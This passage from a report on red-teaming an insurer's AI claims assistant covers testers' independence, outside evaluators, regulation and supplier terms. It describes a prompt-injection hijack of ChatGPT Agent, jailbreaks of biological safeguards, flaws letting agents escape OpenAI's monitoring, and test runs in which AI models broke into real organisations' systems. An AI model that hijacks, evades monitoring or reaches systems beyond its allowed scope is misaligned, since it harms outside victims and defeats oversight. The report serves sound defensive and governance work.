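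Rotation can also weaken independence. A claims handler who expects to return to her department next month may not want to embarrass its head. Managers can use transfers to get rid of a persistent tester, or to push unpleasant work onto people who can't easily refuse. The e-commerce engineer told the researchers that men had once done most of her company's testing for AI-generated pornography, but managers gradually gave it to women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to quit. The insurer should fix the rotation dates in advance and let testers opt out of distressing work.

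#### Periodic outside review

Once a year, an outside reviewer could compare the tests the team proposed with those it ran, and the draft reports with the final ones. The reviewer could repeat a few attacks and try some that aren't on any list. An annual review comes too late to help a product that has already launched, but a reviewer who finds that most tests ended in the week before a launch can get the next year's schedule changed.

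Outsourced testers also came under pressure, so it matters who pays them. The board or the chief risk officer should choose the firm, pay it and receive its report directly. If the head of claims hires the reviewer, the reviewer may have the same conflict of interest that the review was supposed to detect. The university researchers in the interviews had more freedom, and two described taking their findings straight to the regulators. A reviewer who worked inside the company for several months might notice informal hints that someone who visits once a year would miss.

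The broker with 40 employees has no chief risk officer and only one person responsible for testing, so it can't rotate the role. That person can still report to the owner rather than to the chatbot's developer. If the owner wants to launch despite a finding, he can write his reasons under it, and the testing firm that the broker hires before the next major change can read them.

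## What do outside testers add, and what limits them?

Outside reviewers can check whether managers have pressured the insurer's red team. They may also have skills that the insurer can't afford to keep on staff, and they haven't learned to overlook the same things as its employees. But the company under test usually decides whether to let them in and how long they stay, and has to agree to what they publish.

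| Tester | Access | Time | Expertise | Who pays | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired firm | Whatever the client grants, often the whole product | Days or weeks | AI security and test methods | The client | Usually needs the client's consent |
| Government institute | Unreleased models and internal documents, if the supplier agrees | Sometimes months | Cybersecurity, biology, national security | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement |
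| Academic or regional partner | From public access to early versions | Often part-time | Languages, local knowledge, new methods | Grants or the company | Academics expect to publish, but the company may ask to see drafts |
| Open reporting scheme | What any user has | No limit | Anyone's | Nobody, or the company through rewards | Wide, with some legal risk |

These terms are typical, but an agreement can change any of them. A hired firm is the only outside tester the insurer can count on getting, because government institutes choose their own subjects, academics need a research question worth publishing, and nobody can require unaffiliated people to find flaws.

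### What two government institutes found at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes flaws that government testers found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and websites for its user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received early access, which helped its team understand how the product worked. The team attacked the released version in July 2025.

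The team found two conventional security vulnerabilities. It at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have remotely controlled the computer the agent was using for the session and impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

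OpenAI calls both vulnerabilities novel, so its own testers had evidently missed them. It credits the mix of skills on CAISI's team for the discovery. Software security specialists alone might have dismissed the vulnerabilities as harmless, and language model specialists alone might never have found them. The insurer's red team should therefore keep a list of findings it rated harmless and retry them whenever it discovers a new way to mislead the assistant.

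The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested something different, OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests and not just one. The work began in May 2025 and continued through both products' releases that summer, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers much more than a customer gets:

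- prototypes of its safeguards
- versions of the models with some protections removed
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- the option to switch off some safeguards, so that the testers could examine others separately

Each time AISI broke a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and AISI tested it again. AISI found more than a dozen flaws this way. Some required changes to the product or to how OpenAI enforced its policy, and others led OpenAI to retrain its filters. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it revealed configuration errors that let harmful material in or out unmoderated.

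OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A criminal would not have had that advantage, so AISI's successes show that flaws existed but not how likely a criminal was to find them. Near the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past all the safeguards at once, and it set off so many alerts while developing them that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

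The main weakness of this evidence is that OpenAI wrote it. OpenAI reports the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, but it doesn't list the flaws or say how many hours the testers spent. Readers can tell that outsiders found some flaws OpenAI's staff had missed, but not whether they found flaws more efficiently than the staff did.

More suppliers have since accepted such tests. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the US and UK institutes test their models before release. The tests are meant to reduce risks to national security and large-scale public safety, so the institutes probably won't test for something like a doctored invoice. The insurer gets a better-tested model, but it still has to find someone to test the claims assistant.

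### Singapore's pairs of deployers and testing firms

Singapore has tried to make that easier. In February 2025, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and its non-profit AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each product had to be in use or on its way to launch, and the tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed it. The firm had to test the product and not only the underlying model, and reviews of paperwork didn't count.

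The pilot's organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board. A hired firm would therefore still need time from the insurer's claims handlers.

The pilot can't show whether the deployers' own staff would have found the same problems, because its rules excluded them as testers. The foundation also wanted to lay the groundwork for a market in outside testing, so it had a reason to present the results favorably. The OECD lists a successor to the pilot, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on July 7, 2025, and continues to connect deployers with testers.

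#### Estimating what a firm adds

The insurer can measure part of a firm's contribution itself by having the firm and its own team test the same version separately. Let a be the number of flaws its own team finds, b the number the firm finds, and c the number that both find. A rough estimate of the total number of flaws is:

N ≈ (a × b) / c

Suppose the in-house team finds 20 flaws and an outside firm finds 12, including 8 that the team also found. The firm found 40% of the team's flaws. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. Together the two have found 24, so about 6 remain undiscovered.

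Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that neither side influences the other. In practice, both tend to find the obvious flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The insurer should therefore read the answer as "at least 6 more". The firm must also start work before it sees the team's report, or the overlap can't be used to estimate the total.

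### Partners who know other places

Some gaps in testing come from where testers live and which languages they speak. Microsoft's red team, for example, wasn't confident that refusals trained in English would carry over to languages with less training data. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes the company's External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), through which Microsoft works with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify new risks and improve its security testing.

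A partner abroad may know about a local fraud that nobody at headquarters has heard of. Since Microsoft runs the alliance, EXTRA probably widens the range of Microsoft's red team more than it increases the team's independence. The insurer could copy the idea cheaply. If many of its customers speak Tagalog, for example, it could ask a university language department for help.

### Reports from anyone

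Even a large alliance leaves out most of the people who use AI. In an April 2025 talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) argues for letting anyone report a flaw. He and other experts from universities, security, the AI industry and civil society estimate that general-purpose AI systems reach about a billion people. He argues that internal teams are excellent but can't cover so many uses, and that they probably lack fluent speakers of some of their users' languages. A doctor, lawyer or journalist may run into a flaw that nobody on those teams would have looked for. Outsiders with no ties to the company are also the most independent testers.

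Longpre doesn't want to replace in-house teams, which he acknowledges have more expertise in the product and deeper access to it. He places groups such as AISI and OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers between company staff and the general public, and says all of them are necessary.

Longpre complains mainly about what happens after somebody finds a flaw. Some people don't report it because they don't know where to. Others email a single company, although the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, or post it on social media to get the credit first. People who find ordinary software flaws have established reporting platforms, some legal protection and a chance of payment. Longpre says Google alone paid them $12 million in a year. In his view, people who find other kinds of AI flaw had almost none of these supports, although OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to offer some rewards.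 He proposes extending these supports to AI and adding a standard form, so that companies can reproduce a flaw quickly and pass the report to everyone who can help fix it.

In July 2026 his group released a system of this kind, FLARE-AI. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues examined 12 existing reporting systems and found five recurring problems. These concern how easily people find the systems, which flaws they cover, what information they collect, how recipients coordinate, and what guidance people get when they report flaws where good intentions are no legal defence. FLARE-AI is meant to send one report to every affected organisation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that at launch it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

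Sharing reports matters because many products depend on the same few models. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* points out that a flaw in one model can spread unnoticed to dozens of products. Suppose a customer tells an insurer that the insurer's assistant followed an instruction written in the margin of a photograph. The insurer can stop automatic payments that afternoon, but only the supplier can retrain the model, and a rival insurer using the same model may have the same problem.

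The argument for open reporting is persuasive on coverage, but it doesn't show how many serious flaws outsiders would report, or how much time a company would spend sorting out duplicates and mistakes. Outsiders also can't see the insurer's logs or payment system, and someone who emails a fake invoice to the live assistant out of curiosity is hard to tell from a fraudster. A reporting scheme for the assistant should therefore offer a practice version with invented money and explicitly forbid testing on the live one.

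### Who decides what outsiders see and publish

Outside testers depend on the company for any access beyond what the public has. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluators of the most capable models often get little time and limited access to the model and information about it, which can make their tests less rigorous and their conclusions less certain. They also found no common way of describing access, so they propose one. Without it, two companies can both claim "external testing" when one company's testers had a chat window for three days and the other's had the training records for three months.

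Outside testers have sometimes had fairly good access to models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveyed AI companies, that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. But testers who have only the model may not be able to tell how the company trained it or what the company's own tests found.

#### Edits and summaries

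Publication terms can weaken a report without changing its conclusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed OpenAI's safety testing of its open gpt-oss models in 2025. METR (2025) had recommended that OpenAI set clear criteria for its risk thresholds, and wanted to compare a draft paper with the published one to show how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR agreed and says its conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some of the evidence about whether OpenAI had acted on the advice.

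OpenAI imposed tighter terms in a pilot from July 21 to August 11, 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and their work computers stayed in the building. They found several vulnerabilities that could have let agents escape monitoring.

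OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the researchers had no right to disclose any removals on their own. OpenAI later told the researchers that it had patched every flaw affecting its deployed safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the patches. Outside readers therefore know that the pilot found flaws OpenAI had missed, but they can't judge how serious the flaws were or whether the patches work.

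#### Money and invitations

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and free use of their models, as METR's *Featured Research* discloses. METR can't lose a fee over a harsh report, but it might lose the next invitation, whereas a commercial firm could lose both.

Companies have some good reasons for wanting control over what outside testers publish. A report on how a model evades monitoring could help an attacker, and details of its training could help a competitor. But the same details may be necessary for judging the risk. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that such conflicts have led to disputes and redactions, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish.

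The insurer's contract should let the testing firm tell the board about any passage that managers asked it to remove, and should have the firm return to retest the repairs. The firm doesn't need to publish anything, because a public description of the forged approval note would mainly help fraudsters.

### Evaluators inside the suppliers

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would host them too. Both pledges came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

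Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's announcement set four conditions for a good evaluator: the expertise to notice when a test has failed, financial and operational independence, enough access to see how the company trains and protects its models, and freedom to publish.

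Anthropic has created three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has the lowest. Evaluators at that level examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR will twice assess OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but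 will also publish findings.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. Some of Apollo's terms come from its announcement, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, with a few exceptions | Freely with staff whom OpenAI has approved; otherwise Apollo has to involve OpenAI first |
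| Redactions | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

METR's exceptions at Anthropic are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. Under an unusual restriction at OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

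Several researchers think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow tasks, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics seem right, since most employees don't need permission to talk to colleagues. thezvi agrees with them but also praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI chose to host them voluntarily.

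Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what it promised, but six people can read only a small part of what the company produces. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. A small team can still do useful work if it chooses its own samples, as financial auditors do. The larger difference from banking is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own examiners instead of having regulators choose them.

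There is little evidence yet of what the office space and computers added. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on October 20 and November 5, but it had also reviewed earlier Anthropic reports from outside.

The insurer can use these reports to compare suppliers, but they probably won't cover the claims assistant. A supplier that hosts six evaluators doesn't necessarily have a safer model than one that hosts none.

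### When a supplier buys the tester

An outside tester can also lose its independence when an AI developer buys it. On March 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo. OpenAI says more than a quarter of the 500 largest US companies use Promptfoo's testing tool. The purchase was subject to the usual closing conditions, and the project has since described itself as part of OpenAI. RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026) reports that the companies didn't disclose the price. Investors had valued Promptfoo at about $85.5 million in 2025.

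OpenAI plans to build the tool into Frontier, its platform for creating AI agents, and to keep supporting the open-source version. This could do a lot of good, because some companies that would never have set up their own tests will run the ones that come with the platform. But a company that builds an agent on Frontier and checks it with Frontier's tests relies on one supplier for both, much as it would if it read that supplier's system card.

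OpenAI owns Promptfoo, which developers use to compare OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic and Google. OpenAI can now influence which attacks the tool includes by default and which faults its developers fix first. Even without deliberate rigging, a default that happens to favor OpenAI's models might survive for years. There is no evidence that this has happened.

Switching to another popular free tool wouldn't solve the insurer's problem, because NVIDIA owns garak, Microsoft owns PyRIT, and both companies also sell AI. The insurer can write its most important attacks itself, store them in a form that several tools can run, and use two tools with different owners when it compares suppliers. Its contract with a testing firm should require the firm to announce any change of owner and allow the insurer to leave with its data if that happens. Otherwise, a model supplier that buys the firm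 might also get a detailed list of the weaknesses in a customer's product, including attacks that work on a competitor's model.

### When a test harms someone else

In 2026, tests of AI systems harmed organisations that had no part in them. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then reviewed records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

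| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Anthropic, with the testing company Irregular |
| Who controlled the environment | OpenAI | Irregular, though Anthropic wrote the models' instructions |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, up to three months later |
| Who told the victims | Hugging Face already knew | Anthropic |

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents had probably carried it out. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that the exercise was called ExploitGym.

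In the other cases, Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether the test environment could reach the internet. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had found all three incidents by July 24. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins and might never have learned of them without the review. In the most serious incident, a model had reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

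Anthropic's account is unusually frank about the company's own mistakes. Anthropic admits that neither party properly checked the connections beforehand or watched the tests closely enough, and says it will approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. But the account also shows how hard it can be to identify the victims. In one incident, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic notified the operators of the site that hosted the software and the company whose systems the model then entered, but it doesn't mention telling the owners of the other 14.

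An insurer that hires a firm to attack its claims assistant faces the same risk on a smaller scale. The test copy might email a real garage, or the firm's software might attack a hospital's website because its address appears on a medical bill. The contract should give each of these duties to a named person:

| Duty | What to settle before the test |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which systems the testers and their software may reach |
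| Isolation | Who checks that the test copy can't reach anything else, and who repeats the check after every change |
| Monitoring | Who watches while the test runs, including at night, and who can stop it |
| Records | Who reads the logs afterwards, and within how many days |
| Warning victims | Who contacts anyone harmed, and within how many hours |
| Costs | Who pays for repairs to other people's systems |

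Isolation is the duty each company is most likely to leave to the other. The insurer should have the firm's engineer check the connections, then have its own engineer repeat the check without relying on the firm's notes. The deadline for warning victims should run from when either company suspects harm, because they could argue for weeks about who caused it. The confidentiality clause also needs an exception for these warnings. As firms usually draft the clause, a tester who discovers that the assistant has sent a stranger's medical file to a garage might need the insurer's permission before telling the stranger.

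## What do laws, regulators and contracts require or allow?

A contract can specify who does what in a test, but for some companies a regulator has already decided who may do the testing. Lawmakers wrote few of the relevant rules with AI red teams in mind, and several apply only to suppliers or only to banks.

| Rule | Whom it addresses | What it covers | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
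| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Deployers that are financial firms | Attacks on live computer systems | Binding |
| US guidance on model risk | Deployers that are banks | Checks on statistical models | Not enforceable |
| US framework for bank examiners | Examiners, and indirectly the banks they visit | Generative AI and agents | Not enforceable |
| EU AI Act's duty of adversarial testing | Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models | Attacks on the model | Binding |
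| EU Code of Practice | Suppliers that sign it | Outside evaluation of the model | Voluntary |
| Texas AI act | Suppliers and deployers | A defence for firms that find their own violations | Binding |
| Illinois audit rule | Large suppliers | Audits | Audits start in 2028 |

### Europe's rule on inside and outside testers

DORA is a cybersecurity law for banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU. It was not written for AI, but it deals directly with whether a firm may test itself. Some firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing, which works much like the European Central Bank's covert tests. The main rules are in Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (European Union, 2022). At least every three years, a selected firm must test live systems that support its critical or important functions. Its supervisor checks the scope and can ask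 for more or fewer tests.

DORA does not require most firms to run threat-led penetration tests. Supervisors select firms whose failure could disrupt the financial sector or whose technology carries particular risks, and the EU expected only a small percentage of firms to bear the cost. According to DORA TLPT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing, explained*, an unofficial guide, DORA has applied since January 17, 2025, and the first round of tests is due by January 17, 2028.

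| Firm | Internal testers | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Bank that EU rules class as significant | Not allowed for these tests | Every test |
| Other selected firm | Allowed, if the supervisor approves | At least every third test |
| Firm that no supervisor has selected | Allowed for its ordinary security tests | Optional |

Article 27 sets the conditions for using internal testers. According to ISO Docs' *Article 27, Requirements For Testers For The Carrying Out Of TLPT*, the firm must get its supervisor's approval, give the testers adequate resources, avoid conflicts of interest while designing and carrying out the test, and get its information about likely attackers from an outside provider. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds more detailed standards for internal testers.

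A firm's ordinary security tests also require independent testers, who may be employees or outsiders, according to Cyber Management Alliance's *DORA Resilience Testing Requirements*. For the insurer, this probably rules out a tester who built the payment connection or whose bonus depends on the launch date.

A firm that tests every three years can meet the rule by hiring outsiders for every third test, or once every nine years. In that time, an insurer could replace the model behind its claims assistant several times. The stricter rule for significant banks shows that lawmakers trusted outsiders more where a failure would do the most damage, but it isn't evidence that outsiders find more flaws.

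A DORA test may also miss the claims assistant entirely, even though paying claims could well count as an important function, which would bring the assistant into scope. Testers who imitate a real attacker might steal an employee's password and never send a doctored invoice. If the insurer wants the assistant attacked, it should propose this when it agrees the scope with its supervisor.

#### When the supplier has to take part

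DORA's testing duty falls on the insurer, not on the model's supplier. If the test covers a technology service the insurer buys, the insurer must make sure the supplier takes part, and the insurer remains fully responsible for complying with the law.

A large supplier may object that an attack on its live service could harm customers outside the financial sector or expose their data. In such cases, the European Union allows pooled testing, in which the supplier hires an outside tester, several financial firms take part, and one of them directs the work. The test counts for every participating firm.

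This could suit ten insurers that use the same model, because they wouldn't each have to pay for the same attack on it. Each would still have to test its own assistant.

After the test, the firm sends its supervisor a summary of the findings and its plans for repairs. The supervisor then issues an attestation, which allows supervisors in other EU countries to recognise the test. It confirms that the firm tested according to the rules, not that its systems are secure, so an insurer that receives one from a business partner should still ask about the findings.

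### Effective challenge in US banks

US bank supervisors rely more on guidance. From 2011, their main text on checking models was a letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded its own 2011 version, so advice based on the 2011 text is out of date.

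The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge". The experts who challenge a model need:

- the expertise to make a critical and objective assessment
- enough independence to stay objective
- the standing and influence within the organisation to get things changed

This is a more practical test of independence than the ISO/IEC definition, which no in-house team can meet. An employee can provide effective challenge if her managers let her stay objective and act on what she finds. The six junior testers who faced seventeen senior engineers in China would probably have failed this test because they lacked standing, however skilled they were. The Federal Reserve also considers the rigour of a review more important than the reviewers' position in the organisation.

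#### Checking a bought model

The guidance treats validation, a check of whether a model performs as expected, as an important part of managing bought models. The bank's own staff or outsiders can do it. The supplier may keep its code, data or methods secret, but the bank should learn about the model's design, the data behind it and its performance. It should then compare the model's results with what happens in practice, and document and evaluate any changes it makes to suit its business.

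Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If a bank needs a model urgently, the guidance suggests telling the people involved about the model's limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The insurer could apply the same principle by sending every payment to a clerk until the red team has finished its tests.

The guidance does not require banks to red-team chatbots. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

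The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that estimates the risk of fraud in a loan application, but not a language model that reads the application. The agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for language models through their existing risk management. In April the agencies also planned a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, which would gather comments but not create rules.

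### What examiners may ask about generative AI

The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, 2026, with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that helps examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The title is misleading because the US government now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), adds that the OCC used AI to help prepare the document.

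The OCC's AI supervisory framework has 16 topics in six groups. One group, assurance, covers evidence that controls keep working. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), this evidence can come from red-team tests, tests in which another model grades the answers, independent challenge and audits. Uses that are risky, highly autonomous or fast-changing may need more frequent challenge.

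Examiners are to judge a product mainly by what could happen if it fails. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start transactions might be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps employees write drafts. The framework describes four levels of risk, from tools under full human control to autonomous systems that could seriously harm customers.

For the claims assistant, this means its authority to make payments matters more than the quality of its model. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that, under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or its supplier changes the model.

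The framework also covers clerks who approve too many actions too quickly. A reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to reject an action. If the assistant prepares every payment for one-click approval and a clerk has to review 800 in an eight-hour shift, she has about 36 seconds for each. The red team can test this control by adding forged claims to her queue and counting how many she rejects.

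A bank that buys an AI system is generally still responsible for how it uses that system. Greenberg Traurig explains that this applies even when the model is part of another product. For example, a bank might buy customer-service software without realising that it relies on a model from a company the bank has no contract with. The bank's red team should therefore find out whose model the software uses before planning a test.

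#### Why banks will probably follow it anyway

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) says the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC plans to keep revising it.

But examiners were asking about these subjects before the framework came out. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* quoted an unnamed source who said that AI came up in every bank examination. By October, regulators were asking how banks keep agents within their authority and how they would shut them down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. A bank that has tested shutting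 down its agents can answer the second question with a record of the test instead of only describing what it expects to happen.

The OCC doesn't supervise insurers, so the framework doesn't cover the claims assistant. The framework's questions would still make a good checklist for the insurer's chief risk officer, but they shouldn't limit what the red team tests. Otherwise, the team could end up like the Chinese testers who worked from regulators' lists of forbidden words.

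### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's clearest red-teaming duty is in Article 55, which requires suppliers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, and to run and document adversarial tests to identify and reduce the risks. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, which only very large models reach. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

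The act lets a supplier use its own staff for this testing. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for suppliers to show that they comply with the act. Suppliers that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models too, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the supplier has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can do this work, but it means that signing doesn't guarantee an outside evaluation of every model.

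An insurer that builds a product on another company's AI model might not see the results of the supplier's red teaming. The EU AI Act requires suppliers to keep a description of their adversarial testing for the EU's AI Office. Companies that build products on the model are entitled to separate documents, which must explain its capabilities and limitations but needn't include the red team's findings. The insurer will have to rely on the system card or ask for more in its contract.

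The act doesn't require every deployer to red-team its AI. Its heavier duties for products concern "high-risk" uses, and most of these duties don't apply yet. In insurance, the high-risk list covers assessing risks and setting prices for individuals' life and health policies. An assistant that pays for household repairs probably isn't on the list, but a later product from the insurer that used the same model to price health policies would be.

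An insurer's duties for a high-risk product also depend on its role under the act. The act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into use under its own name. An insurer that builds its own pricing tool on a bought model can therefore be both the tool's provider and its deployer. As a provider, it would have to test the tool and make it suitably accurate and secure. Its main duties as a deployer would be to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool and monitor how it works.

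### Two approaches in US states

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, gives companies that develop or deploy AI in the state a defence if they discover their own violations through testing. The act specifically mentions adversarial and red-team testing, which a company's own staff can carry out. Companies therefore have less reason to avoid setting up a red team for fear that its reports will be written proof that they knew about flaws.

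The defence is narrow because the act bans only a few uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. If the claims assistant rejects a valid claim, the policyholder can still rely on ordinary insurance and contract law, and the Texas defence won't help the insurer.

Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo audits from 2028. Like the EU's adversarial testing requirement, this rule applies to suppliers. The audits could give the insurer better evidence about its model supplier.

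### Whether supplier terms allow the test

The insurer also needs its supplier's permission for some attacks. The insurer owns the claims assistant, but each doctored invoice goes to a model on the supplier's computers, where the supplier's terms of use apply.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to circumvent its safeguards or to do safety testing that OpenAI hasn't asked for. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 is narrower. It forbids customers to bypass the model's restrictions to get harmful output, for example through jailbreaks or prompt injection, unless Anthropic has authorised this beforehand. Both companies can suspend customers who break the rules. They revise these policies from time to time, so the insurer should check the version that applies on the day of the test.

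The difference matters for the doctored invoices, which the insurer's team uses to test whether its own assistant will make a false payment from an empty test account. Under Anthropic's wording, the insurer could argue that the test doesn't produce harmful output, although the reference to prompt injection makes that argument uncertain. Under OpenAI's wording, the team might break the rules just by running a safety test without an invitation. Neither company seems likely to object to customers checking their own products, but the insurer shouldn't rely on that when it can ask for written permission.

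A suspension could do more damage than the flaw the team was looking for. Suppose the team sends 300 doctored invoices through the account that the live assistant uses. The supplier might block the account because its monitoring can't distinguish the testers from a fraudster, and that would stop every customer's claim. OpenAI switched off its bans for the UK government's testers, but the insurer can't count on the same treatment. It should use a separate account for tests and ask whether suspending that account could also affect the rest of the company.

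#### Safe harbours for researchers

Independent researchers have a harder time because they have no contract to negotiate. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI companies offer independent researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would protect good-faith research from lawsuits by the company. The technical one would protect researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for them, and would give them a fair way to appeal.

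The technical part may matter more in practice, because a company can suspend an account in seconds and a researcher without access can't finish the study. One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. A trusted body could check applicants beforehand, which would solve much of this problem but would favour people with university jobs over, for example, a claims handler who finds a flaw by accident.

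A safe harbour protects a tester only from the company that offers it. It can't stop a garage from suing if the test copy sends the garage harmful files, and it wouldn't have protected testers from claims by the outside organisations that AI tests broke into in 2026.

### Clauses to ask for

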